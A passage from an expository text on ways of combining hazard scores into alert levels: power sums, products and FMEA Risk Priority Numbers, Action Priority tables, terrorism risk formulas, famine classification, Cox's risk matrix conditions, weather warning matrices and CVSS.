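| 2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 2.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 11 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Maximum | 9.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

A overtakes B near p = 2.33, where 9ᵖ + 3 = 4 × 5ᵖ. This value depends on the two profiles and on how the scale is numbered.

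The exponent is easier to understand as a rate of exchange between hazards. In a plain sum with equal weights, one point on any hazard offsets one point on any other. In a power mean with exponent p, a small change in a hazard that scores s₁ offsets a change (s₁/s₂)^(p−1) times as large in a hazard that scores s₂. With p = 3, a small change in a hazard at 9 offsets a change about 81 times as large in a hazard at 1. Low scores can still offset a high one, but the change required rises steeply with the ratio between the scores.

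Designers could choose p the way Munda and Nardo would have them choose weights. They could ask a panel which uniform profile is as bad as A. If the panel picks (6, 6, 6, 6), p must be about 3.4. This works only if the distances between scores are meaningful, because renumbering the scale would change the answer.

Because the power mean divides by the number of hazards, it can give an acceptable result even when one hazard is unacceptable, whatever the finite exponent p. For the profile (8, 0, 0, 0), it equals 8 / 4^(1/p), which is always below 8. The power sum avoids this fault because its result is at least as high as the highest score, but it can produce false alarms.

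The designers of one air pollution index nevertheless described their function as free of both ambiguity and eclipsing. They objected that plain sums and square roots of summed squares raise unnecessary alarms, and that the maximum is a poor tool for managing pollution because it ignores changes in the other pollutants. Economou calls their formula a "root sum exponential" and included two versions of it in a comparison using data from four Ontario cities. The formula is a power sum, so the three profiles can be used to test whether it avoids both problems.

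With an exponent of 2.5, B scores 5 × 4^0.4, or about 8.7. That is above the limit of 8 although none of its four hazards is above 5, so the function is ambiguous. The problem gets worse with more hazards, since ten hazards at 3.2 each would also exceed the limit. Raising the exponent to 3 brings B down to 7.9, but (7, 7, 7, 7) still scores 11.1.

The earlier tests showed that an exponent of 11 passes when scores are whole numbers, but pollutant readings rarely produce whole numbers. Avoiding a false alarm takes an exponent above 110 for four scores of 7.9, and above 1,100 for four scores of 7.99. At any finite exponent, four scores close enough to the limit will set off a false alarm.

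Only the maximum gives levels that avoid both faults at every boundary, so no other formula can solve this. A power sum lets changes in pollutants other than the highest affect the level, and it gives fewer false alarms than a plain sum. The designer has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for that sensitivity.

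## Multiplying the scores

Multiplying is the right way to combine a probability with a loss. Suppose a warehouse has a 2% chance of flooding in any year, and a flood would cost its owner €500,000. Over many years, floods would cost an average of 0.02 × €500,000 = €10,000 a year, which is the expected loss. Drains that halve the chance of a flood would halve the expected loss, and so would doors that halve the damage.

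If the warehouse also has a 0.1% chance each year of a fire that would cost €4 million, the expected loss from fire is €4,000 a year. Flooding is the bigger risk by this measure, and converting to dollars doesn't change that because it multiplies both figures by the same amount. If a €4 million loss would bankrupt the owner, they may still worry more about fire, because the expected loss gives no extra weight to bankruptcy.

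*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) compares two machines that leak fuel. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, and the other leaks 10 pounds once a week. Multiplying the actual quantities shows that the first loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. Under a US military standard that rates frequency and severity in steps, the second leak would arguably get the higher rating, because each spill is larger.

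### One low score hides the rest

The owner adds €10,000 and €4,000 to find the total expected loss at the warehouse. Flood and fire are parallel hazards, so multiplying their expected losses would make no sense. If the owner made fire impossible, the product would drop to zero even though the expected loss from flooding would be unchanged.

For the same reason, profile A = (9, 1, 1, 1) ranks far below profile B = (5, 5, 5, 5), with a product of 9 compared with 625, even if A's first hazard is dangerous on its own. Multiplying also makes the result most sensitive to the mildest hazards. Raising A's second score from 1 to 2 doubles the product to 18, but raising its first score from 9 to 10 only increases it to 10.

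### The Risk Priority Number

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or manufacturing process could fail and decide which to fix first. A team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise.
- Detection is how likely the failure is to escape the planned tests, so 10 means that no test would catch it.

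The Risk Priority Number (RPN) is the three scores multiplied together and ranges from 1 to 1,000. Barsalou (2022) notes in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that an analysis can have hundreds of entries. Teams traditionally start with the highest RPNs and stop when time or money runs out.

The three scores describe factors that act together, because a failure harms a customer only if it occurs and escapes the tests. If severity were a cost and the other two were probabilities, the product would be the expected cost of failures that reach customers. Detection reduces the expected harm, because a fault that a factory catches before delivery never reaches a driver. Krisper's objection that being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe is true, but it concerns severity alone. The main problem with multiplying the scores is that they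 are neither costs nor probabilities.

A failure scored (10, 2, 2) for severity, occurrence and detection could kill someone, but it is rare and tests usually catch it. Multiplying the scores gives an RPN of 40. A failure scored (4, 4, 4), such as a rattle that annoys most customers, has an RPN of 64 and so ranks higher.

Whether that order is wrong depends on what a step on each scale represents. Suppose each step doubles the harm or probability being scored. The expected harm is then proportional to 2^(S+O+D), which gives 2¹⁴ for the first failure and 2¹² for the second. The first is four times as bad, so the RPN ranks the two in the wrong order. If the scores were instead proportional to harm and probability, the RPN would rank them correctly.

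When each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, the scores act as logarithms, so adding them is correct. In the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, engineers add the ranks for severity, exposure and controllability to find the safety level a component needs. Krisper describes these three scales as logarithmic.

### Ties and renumbering

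Wheeler (2011) points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000 but takes only 120 different values. A direct count confirms this. Numbers with a prime factor above 7 can't occur, and no values fall between 900 and 1,000. The values also bunch near the bottom, so an RPN of 360 looks modest but is higher than the RPNs of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores.

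Any alert level has far fewer values than the RPN, so the RPN's small number of values isn't a fault in itself. It matters more which failures share a value, and up to 24 combinations of ratings can share one. Wheeler compares two failures with an RPN of 360. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, though design checks have a fair chance of catching it. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that is equally common and that design checks can't catch.

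The ranking has little support because it can change when the scales are renumbered, even if the steps stay in the same order. If the top step is 20 instead of 10 and all other steps keep their numbers, the dangerous failure scores 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 and ranks above the rattle, which scores 64.

Even starting the scales at 0 instead of 1 can reverse the ranking of two failures. On the usual scales, a failure scored (10, 10, 1) has an RPN of 100, and one scored (2, 2, 2) has an RPN of 8. With 1 subtracted from every score, the first RPN becomes 9 × 9 × 0 = 0 and the second becomes 1, so a constant, life-threatening failure that the tests almost always catch ranks below a trivial one. The ranking changes because multiplying scores requires scales with a true zero, and "almost certain to be detected" does not mean there is zero chance of missing the failure.

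Wheeler suggests writing the scores side by side instead of multiplying them. With scales from 1 to 5, a failure with severity 5, occurrence 1 and detection 1 gets the code 511, and teams sort the codes from highest to lowest. This uses only the order of the steps on each scale, so renumbering them in the same order can't change the ranking. But occurrence and detection matter only when two failures have the same severity, so 511 comes before 455, a slightly less severe failure that happens all the time and that no test catches.

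### Why the car industry replaced the number

Car makers didn't always rely on the RPN alone. According to Quality Digest (2020), the earlier US method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. That rule would have caught the failure scored (10, 2, 2). An earlier standard from SAE International, an engineering association, also played down RPN thresholds as the main reason to act. Some customers still made suppliers lower every RPN above a set limit, a practice Barsalou advises against.

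In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US trade body, and the German car industry association VDA published a joint handbook. AIAG (2019) announced that the handbook's Action Priority tables would replace the RPN. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a white paper from VDA's quality centre, explains that the original reason for the project was that suppliers to European and North American manufacturers had to work with two sets of scoring tables, which caused confusion.

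*AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019), a slide presentation by an AIAG director, gave two reasons for dropping the RPN. It weights severity, occurrence and detection equally, and different combinations of scores can give the same value. For example, (10, 8, 1), a common safety failure that tests nearly always catch, and (1, 8, 10), a failure with no noticeable effect, both give 80.

Weighting the scores unequally wouldn't by itself have required a table. Squaring severity would give it more influence, whereas doubling it would double every RPN and leave the ranking unchanged. With severity squared, the failure scored (10, 2, 2) would get 400 and the one scored (4, 4, 4) would get 256. The result would still depend on how the steps are numbered, which a table avoids.

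Action Priority assigns High, Medium or Low to each of the 1,000 combinations, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a VDA QMC presentation on the draft, states that at High the team must either improve its controls or document why they are adequate. At Medium it should do one or the other, and at Low it could make improvements. The presentation stresses that the levels rank the need for action rather than the risk.

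The table below gives the RPN and the Action Priority for several failures, using the matrix that Barsalou prints.

| Severity, occurrence, detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 4, 1) | 28 | Medium |
| (10, 2, 2) | 40 | Low |
| (4, 4, 4) | 64 | Low |
| (2, 8, 5) | 80 | Medium |
| (10, 5, 2) | 100 | High |
| (2, 10, 5) | 100 | Medium |
| (5, 2, 10) | 100 | Low |
| (10, 3, 4) | 120 | Low |
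| (3, 7, 10) | 210 | Low |

The new method separates the three failures that share an RPN of 100, but it ties the dangerous failure with the rattle, since both are Low. It also ranks a frequent flaw that customers barely notice, (2, 8, 5), above a rare failure that could kill, (10, 3, 4), while the RPN ranked them the other way round. So severity has the most weight in the table, but it doesn't always come first, whereas in Wheeler's code it does. The draft recommended that managers review failures with a severity of 9 or 10 only if their priority was High or Medium, which is a weaker safeguard than the old rule of attending to all of them.

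Action Priority passes the weak form of the order test, because raising a score never lowers the priority in the printed matrix. The matrix entries are still judgments that a committee can change. A failure scored (5, 5, 5) was High in the 2018 draft for product designs but is Low in the later matrix. The committee may also have changed what a 5 means, so the two entries might not describe quite the same failure.

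To test whether the switch would reduce the work, Barsalou simulated 10,000 failures, with every score from 1 to 10 equally common. About 32% were rated High, while 51% had an RPN of at least 100, a limit he chose for the comparison. Teams that acted only on High failures would do less work, but those that also acted on Medium ones would do about as much as before. Real failures don't spread evenly over the scales, so the amount of work a company saves could differ a lot from these results.

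### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A product can also mislead when every factor is an actual probability or loss. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised the formula in the title, which several methods used to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure from terrorists. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does.

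Cox objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the factors, which can reverse its ranking. Suppose a successful attack on either of two sites would cost €100 million. At the first site, a gate is locked in half of all months and open in the rest, and attackers come only when it is open.

| | Chance of attack in a month | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First site, gate locked | 0% | 10% |
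| First site, gate open | 2% | 90% |
| First site, average month | 1% | 50% |
| Second site, every month | 1% | 70% |

Analysts who multiply the monthly averages get an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × €100 million = €500,000 a month for the first site and €700,000 for the second. But all attacks on the first site come when the gate is open, so its true expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 × €100 million = €900,000 a month, and the analysts would protect the wrong site.

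The size of the error follows from a standard formula in probability, where E is an average and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

E(T × V) = E(T) × E(V) + Cov(T, V)

At the first site, the product of the averages is 0.005 and the covariance is 0.004, so the average product is 0.009. Multiplying the averages is correct only if the covariance is zero. Intelligent attackers make a covariance of zero unlikely because they look for weak points.

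Multiplication works here if the analysts use the right probability. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, define the second factor as the chance that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs". At the first site that chance is 90%, and 0.01 × 0.9 × €100 million gives the correct €900,000. They argue that the difficulty then lies in estimating this chance, because it depends on how the attacker decides when to strike. An attacker who waits for a near-certain opportunity will succeed more often than an impatient one, and the formula does not account for this difference.

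The attacker may also learn something that the defender doesn't know. In one of their examples, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. If the attacker picks B, defending against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 480,000.

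Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. B has a 60% chance of working, and if it wouldn't work, the attacker tries A. Defending against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Splitting the defence is now the better choice, even though the initial estimates for A and B are the same.

The formula's defenders included the risk analyst Barry Ezell and his colleagues. In a 2010 paper, which Brown and Cox quote, they called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether for attacks, natural disasters or equipment failures. Ezell later replied to Brown and Cox that he and his colleagues had already identified these limitations in their paper, that intelligence analysts do consider what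 terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that a method would work at full scale.

Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of facts that only the attacker knows. They also argued that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Such a counterexample shows that the formula can misrank targets, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice, or that the optimisation and simulation methods they prefer would do better in a national programme. Their stronger point is that nobody had shown the formula to produce better results than chance, and an agency that spends money according to a formula ought to have such evidence.

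### The geometric mean

The geometric mean ranks profiles exactly as the product does. It suits quantities with a true zero because, as the Dutch pollution figures showed, changing the unit of one quantity doesn't change the ranking. Doubling one pollutant offsets halving another, whatever the units.

Another advantage of the geometric mean is that it penalises uneven scores, according to Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*. They give the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income, as an example of an index that uses it. High scores are good in that index, so a country can't easily make up for very poor health with high incomes.

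For hazards, where high scores are bad, the same property is a drawback because the geometric mean gives the uneven profile A a milder result than B.

A designer can reverse the scale by subtracting each score from 10, so that high numbers mean safety. The capability slider in the Systemic Risk Index does this. Profile A becomes (1, 9, 9, 9), with a geometric mean of 5.2, and B stays at 5, so A still comes out slightly safer. A hazard pulls the whole result down to the worst possible value only when it reaches 10, because its safety score is then zero. The subtraction also makes the method sensitive to changes of unit, because the ratios now depend on where the designer put the top of the scale.

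None of this helps with ordinal levels, because a drop from 4 to 2 on a severity scale doesn't mean that severity has halved. Taking the cube root of every RPN would give numbers from 1 to 10, but the failure scored (10, 2, 2) would get 3.4 and still rank below the rattle, which would get 4.

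## Reading the level from a table

A lookup table can express any combining rule, because its designer chooses every entry. Suppose two dimensions are each scored low, medium or high. If the designer enters the higher of the two scores in every cell, the table applies the worst-hazard rule. If the designer enters the lower score instead, the level is high only when both scores are high.

| The two scores | Higher step entered | Lower step entered |
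|---|---|---|
| Low and low | Low | Low |
| Low and medium | Medium | Low |
| Low and high | High | Low |
| Medium and medium | Medium | Medium |
| Medium and high | High | Medium |
| High and high | High | High |

The full grid has nine cells and each can hold any of three levels, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill it. Only 175 of them are order-preserving, meaning that the alert level never falls when a hazard gets worse, so a committee that doesn't check for this could easily choose a grid that violates it.

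### Requiring every condition at once

Governments and aid agencies use an all-conditions rule to decide whether a food crisis is a famine. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) rates hunger on a scale from Phase 1 (Minimal) to Phase 5 (Famine). According to IPC (2024), an area is in Famine when it meets three conditions:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
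- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

These criteria come from the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021). The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) was still using that version for its maps in March 2026.

Surveyors often can't reach the worst areas, so the IPC allows some inference. Analysts classify an area as "Famine with solid evidence" if there is clear evidence for all three conditions, and as "Famine with reasonable evidence" if there is clear evidence for two and they judge that the area has probably met the third. FEWS NET stresses that both labels mean the same severity. A table of this rule has 27 cells, because each condition can be shown, judged likely, or neither. Four of the cells mean famine: the one where all three conditions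 are shown, and the three where two are shown and the third is judged likely.

An all-conditions rule deliberately lets a low measure eclipse a high one. An area where 40% of children are malnourished isn't in Famine if its death rate is clearly below the threshold. This would be a bad rule for parallel hazards such as air pollutants, but the three famine conditions are more like symptoms in a diagnosis. Cholera can raise the death rate without any shortage of food, and disease can also leave children malnourished. When all three conditions occur together, starvation is the likely explanation.

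The rule also makes misses more likely than false alarms, the reverse of the worst-hazard rule. Suppose each of three measurements has a 10% chance of landing on the wrong side of its threshold, and the errors are independent. An area below all three thresholds then has a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of being wrongly classified as in famine. A real famine has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of being missed because at least one measurement falls short. Accepting a judgement in place of the third measurement reduces those misses.

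Lateness is harder to fix. In a Lancet paper described in SciTechDaily's *Is the World Misclassifying Famine?* (2026), Ingrid de Zwarte, Alex de Waal and L.H. Lumey object that a death rate records damage already done. They also argue that the IPC developed its mortality thresholds for rural Africa and that these fit middle-income cities poorly. In March 1945, mortality in the big Dutch cities was four times its pre-war level among infants and seven times among children aged one to four. Lumey says that even these increases would not meet today's threshold for children under five.

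The IPC says that many people will have died by the time anyone declares a famine. Phase 4 (Emergency) already includes excess deaths, so nobody has to wait for Phase 5 before sending food. The IPC also publishes a separate "risk of Famine" statement when a famine isn't the most likely outcome but has a realistic chance. The Phase 4 classification and the risk statement help only if governments and donors respond to them, and the word "emergency" may attract less attention than "famine".

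A single level for an area can hide people in worse conditions. The IPC maps an area at the highest phase that affects at least 20% of its population. TRT World's *Gaza famine risk eases briefly, nearly 2M still face hunger crisis* reports the IPC's finding that a ceasefire had offset famine conditions in Gaza in October and November 2025. More than 100,000 people there, about 5% of the population analysed, were still in Phase 5, which the IPC calls Catastrophe for households. More than half a million others, about a quarter, were in Phase 4, so the 20% rule puts the whole area at Phase 4.

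### Three conditions for a risk matrix

It is possible to work out which ways of filling in a table of likelihood and severity make sense. Cox (2008) did this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* for the coloured grids that companies and governments use to rank risks. A 2009 blog post on Eight to Late, *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains the argument. It puts probability and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and defines risk as their product. Green is the lowest level and red the highest.

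The grid below violates **weak consistency**, which requires every point in a red cell to have a higher risk than every point in a green cell.

| Probability | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | Yellow | Red | Red |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | Green | Green | Red |
| 0 to ⅓ | Green | Green | Yellow |

A hazard with probability 0.65 and severity 0.65 is in the green centre cell and has a risk of 0.42. A hazard with probability 0.35 and severity 0.70 is in the red cell to its right, but its risk is only 0.245.

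The same thing happens wherever a red cell shares an edge with a green one. Severity is constant along a vertical edge, so risk increases from bottom to top. A point just inside the green cell near the top therefore has a higher risk than a point just inside the red cell near the bottom. The same argument works from left to right on a horizontal edge. Red and green can therefore never share an edge, so a matrix that has both needs at least one more colour.

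Red can't appear in the bottom row or the left column either. Suppose the bottom-right cell, for improbable disasters, were red. A hazard there with probability 0.05 and severity 0.9 has a risk of 0.045, which is lower than the 0.09 of a hazard in the green bottom-left cell with probability and severity both 0.3. Every cell in the bottom row contains probabilities close to zero, and therefore risks close to zero.

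This second result depends on the lowest likelihood step starting at zero. Suppose instead that this step covers 1% to 10%, the mildest severity step covers losses of €1,000 to €10,000, and the worst covers €10 million to €100 million. The smallest expected loss in the bottom-right cell is then 1% of €10 million, or €100,000, while the largest in the bottom-left cell is 10% of €10,000, or €1,000. The bottom-right cell could therefore be red without breaking weak consistency. Designers who want to mark rare catastrophes in red should state the lowest likelihood the table covers.

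**Betweenness** requires that a hazard growing steadily in both probability and severity pass through an intermediate colour between green and red. A 2×2 grid cannot meet this requirement.

| Probability | Severity 0 to ½ | Severity ½ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ to 1 | Yellow | Red |
| 0 to ½ | Green | Yellow |

This grid satisfies weak consistency, but a hazard that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on both scales jumps straight from green to red. A tiny revision to an estimate could change the advice from "accept" to "act now".

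**Consistent colouring** is based on the idea that equal risks should have the same colour. No grid can achieve this completely, because points of equal risk lie on curves that slope down across the grid, while cell edges are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore asks for it only at the extremes. A cell should be red if its risks reach as high as those in other red cells and none are as low as any in a green cell. The rule for green mirrors this one. Cells get an intermediate colour if they lie between red and green cells or contain risks that overlap with both.

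Suppose a 3×3 grid is green only in the bottom-left corner, red only in the top-right corner, and yellow everywhere else. This grid meets the first two conditions. But a hazard with probability 0.9 and severity 0.1 would be yellow and one with 0.3 on each scale would be green, although both have a risk of 0.09. Risk is never above ⅓ in the left column or bottom row and is at least 4/9 throughout the red cell, so the whole column and row should be green.

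| Probability | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to ⅓ | Green | Green | Green |

Cox proved that this is the only three-colour scheme for a 3×3 grid that satisfies all three conditions. A 4×4 grid also has only one such scheme, in which the left column and bottom row are green, the block of four cells at the top right is red, and the rest are yellow. In larger grids the left column and bottom row must still be green, and the column and row next to them can't contain red.

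In many matrices in use, the colours don't match the risk. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review of oil-industry papers in which most of the matrices had this fault, with some red cells carrying less risk than some yellow ones.

Even with the valid grid, some pairs of hazards are ranked in the wrong order when one of them is yellow, because Cox's conditions guarantee only that every red hazard has a higher risk than every green one. For example, a hazard with probability 0.3 and severity 0.95 has a risk of 0.285 and is green, while one with 0.35 on both scales has a risk of 0.12 and is yellow.

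### How much a matrix can rank

Range compression is Cox's term for a matrix giving the same rating to very different risks. In the bottom-left cell of the 3×3 grid, a hazard that scores 0.01 on both scales has the same colour as one that scores 0.33 on both, although the second risk is more than a thousand times as high. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, gives the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization's sample severity table, which has no separate category for an accident that kills one or two people and so groups it with crashes that cause mass casualties.

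Cox also found that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously compare" fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Most of the other pairs either share a rating or have different ratings whose order is probably right but not certain.

Suppose hazards are spread evenly over the valid 3×3 grid, and someone picks two at random. In about 12% of pairs, one is red and the other green, so the grid is sure to rank them correctly. In 43%, both have the same colour, so the grid doesn't rank them. In the remaining 44%, exactly one is yellow, so the ranking isn't guaranteed to be correct, but it is wrong in only about one in 40 of those pairs, or roughly 1% of all pairs. On these assumptions, the grid's main weakness is that it leaves so many hazards tied.

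Real hazards aren't spread evenly, which can make matters much worse. Small accidents tend to be common and disasters rare, so probability often falls as severity rises. Suppose probability and severity always add up to 0.75, and the analyst uses the 2×2 grid from the discussion of betweenness.

| Probability | Severity | Risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Yellow |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Yellow |
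| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Green |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Green |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Yellow |

Every green hazard on this line has a higher risk than every yellow one, so whenever two hazards differ in colour, the grid ranks them in the wrong order. Choosing at random would do better, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. But the failure depends on the grid as well as the hazards. On the same line, the valid 3×3 grid gives yellow only to hazards near the middle, where the risk is highest, so it makes no errors.

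Some of the problems Cox raised remain even with better colours. Two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk if its severity is uncertain, because one may think of the typical outcome and the other of the worst. A matrix is also a poor guide to spending, since it doesn't show how much each safeguard would cost or how far it would reduce the risk. For example, a cheap fix for a yellow hazard may prevent more harm than an expensive fix for a red one.

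Supporters of matrices mostly defend them as an aid to discussion. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but says they keep a workshop on track, give some consistency and direct attention to the highest priorities. He thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. Krisper, although a critic, notes that people also value matrices when they have little or no data. In a separate reply to the critics, Talbot argues that testing a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs doesn't show how it performs in real use.

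That reply is partly right, since an analyst who knows the hazards can notice an absurd rating and correct it. It applies less to public warnings, because most readers see only the level and weren't in the workshop. Cox pointed out that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, so both their harm and their benefit in practice are uncertain.

### Nested severity categories

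A weather forecaster who uses a risk matrix has no single severity to look up, because a storm might bring 80 mm of rain or 250 mm, each with some probability. The UK Met Office, which pioneered these matrices for weather warnings, shows a single tick on its published grid, but two forecasters with identical estimates could put that tick in different cells.

Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a method that removes this choice. They work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, and their main example is a warning for heavy rain in Sydney over 24 hours. It works in four steps:

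1. Define nested severity categories. "Moderate or worse" means more than 100 mm, "severe or worse" more than 150 mm, and "extreme" more than 200 mm. A fall of 220 mm belongs to all three.
2. Estimate the chance of each category and choose the matching likelihood. Below 10% is unlikely, 10% to 40% is possible, 40% to 70% is likely, and 70% or more is very likely.
3. Mark the matching cell in each category's column.
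4. Issue the highest warning level among the marked cells.

In the example, the chance of more than 100 mm is 66%, so the forecaster marks "likely" in the first column. The chances of more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm both fall under "possible". The highest level among the three marked cells is orange, so the forecaster issues an Orange Warning.

The categories have to be nested because separate ones can reverse the order of two forecasts. Separate categories would be, for example, 100 to 150 mm for "moderate", 150 to 200 mm for "severe", and more than 200 mm for "extreme".

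| Chance of moderate | Chance of severe | Chance of extreme | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | 9% | None |
| 11% | 0% | 0% | Yellow |

The 9-9-9 forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and a real chance of something much worse, but it gives no warning because each figure is just below 10%. The 11-0-0 forecast gives a Yellow Warning with only an 11% chance of moderate rain. With nested categories, the 9-9-9 figures become 27%, 18% and 9%. The first two count as "possible", which is enough for at least a Yellow Warning. The 11-0-0 forecast and its warning stay the same.

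Nesting makes the method order-preserving, so a more severe forecast never gets a lower alert level. If some probability shifts from moderate rain to extreme rain, the chance of each nested category rises or stays the same. The levels in the grid never fall from left to right or from bottom to top, so the highest marked level can't fall either. Taggart and Wilke note that the Met Office's practice may be closer to their method than its published grid suggests, since the criteria in its forecasting software also look nested.

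They also set the whole left column and bottom row to "no warning", as Cox's conditions do with green, but for a different reason. There is nearly always some tiny chance of severe weather, so if "unlikely" included every chance down to zero and an "unlikely" storm led to a Yellow Warning, the warning would nearly always be in force.

### Setting the thresholds from costs

The likelihood thresholds in a matrix are often round numbers, but a designer can calculate them. Let m be the loss from missing an event and f the loss from a false alarm. If the chance of the event is p, staying silent has an expected loss of p × m, and warning has an expected loss of (1 − p) × f. Warning has the lower expected loss when p is above f / (f + m).

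Taggart and Wilke apply this to an invented river town. At 3 metres the water floods a causeway, and the residents consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. At 4 metres it closes the primary school, and a miss is three times as bad, which gives 25%. At 6 metres it breaks through a levee and cuts off a third of the town, and a miss is four times as bad, which gives 20%. (One sentence in the paper puts this last threshold at 25%, but the cost ratio and the rest of the example give 20%.)

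| Chance | Above 3 m | Above 4 m | Above 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| 25% to 50% | None | Orange | Red |
| 20% to 25% | None | None | Red |
| Below 20% | None | None | None |

If the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, the three columns give yellow, orange and no warning, so the town issues an Orange Warning.

This table fails Cox's conditions because red cells touch cells with no warning. Those conditions assume that each hazard occupies one cell and that its danger is probability multiplied by severity, whereas here the forecaster marks a cell in every column, and each column represents a separate decision with its own costs. The alert level can still jump abruptly. If the river will either stay low or break the levee, all three chances are equal, and a revision from 19% to 21% takes the town from no warning to red. Residents may prefer an earlier, milder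 warning even if the cost ratios don't justify one.

The same penalties can be used to score forecasters afterwards. For the 6-metre column, a false alarm adds 0.2 penalty points and a miss adds 0.8. A forecaster who believes the chance is above 20% has a lower expected penalty if they warn, so honest forecasting is the best strategy. Taggart and Wilke also weight the boundaries between levels by importance. In the river town, an error at the boundary between orange and red counts ten times as much as one at the boundary between no warning and yellow.

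The method can also handle parallel hazards in a single table. In another of their examples, "moderate or worse" means hailstones of at least 20 mm or gusts of at least 25 metres per second. The forecaster estimates the chance that at least one of these happens, as in the Storm Prediction Center's outlook for the third day. This can give a higher level than rating hail and wind separately.

### From a formula to a table in software security

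A table gets too big to fill by hand as the number of dimensions grows. Designers faced this problem when they replaced the old scoring formula in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw rated as severe can still pose little risk if it is on a machine that nobody can reach.

According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of ratings, which the designers sorted into 270 groups. They then asked experts to compare typical flaws from different groups, and used the answers to order the groups from least to most severe. Comparing all 36,315 possible pairs of groups would be a lot of work for a panel, but far less than comparing millions of combinations.

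The grouping itself uses small tables. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, from a software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out one of the six. It combines three questions about how easily someone can attack:

- High: the attacker can work over a network, needs no account or other privileges, and doesn't need a user to do anything.
- Medium: at least one of these is true but not all three, and the attack doesn't require physical access to the machine.
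- Low: none of them is true, or the attack requires physical access.

The top level therefore requires all three conditions, while the middle level requires only one of them and the absence of a fourth. The exception for physical access would be hard to express in a weighted sum, because enough points on the other two questions could outweigh it.

The old formula may not have been far wrong. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, tested whether the formula in version 3 matched the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS, and found that it did, within the limits of what the study measured. A table makes it easier to change one judgement without disturbing the others, but its quality still depends on the experts, and their agreement doesn't prove that they ranked the flaws correctly.

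Some security teams don't need a score, because they have to decide when to install a fix. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), also from CERT/CC, uses a decision tree that leads to an action, such as deferring the fix or installing it immediately. The questions include whether attackers are already using the flaw and how exposed the organisation's system is. Organisations can use different trees, since the same flaw has different consequences for a hospital and a software company.

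A decision tree is a lookup table with its cells arranged as branches, but it can skip questions that wouldn't change the result. A table for three questions with three answers each needs 27 cells. If one answer to the first question determines the alert level, nine of those cells become a single ending, and the tree has 19 endings.

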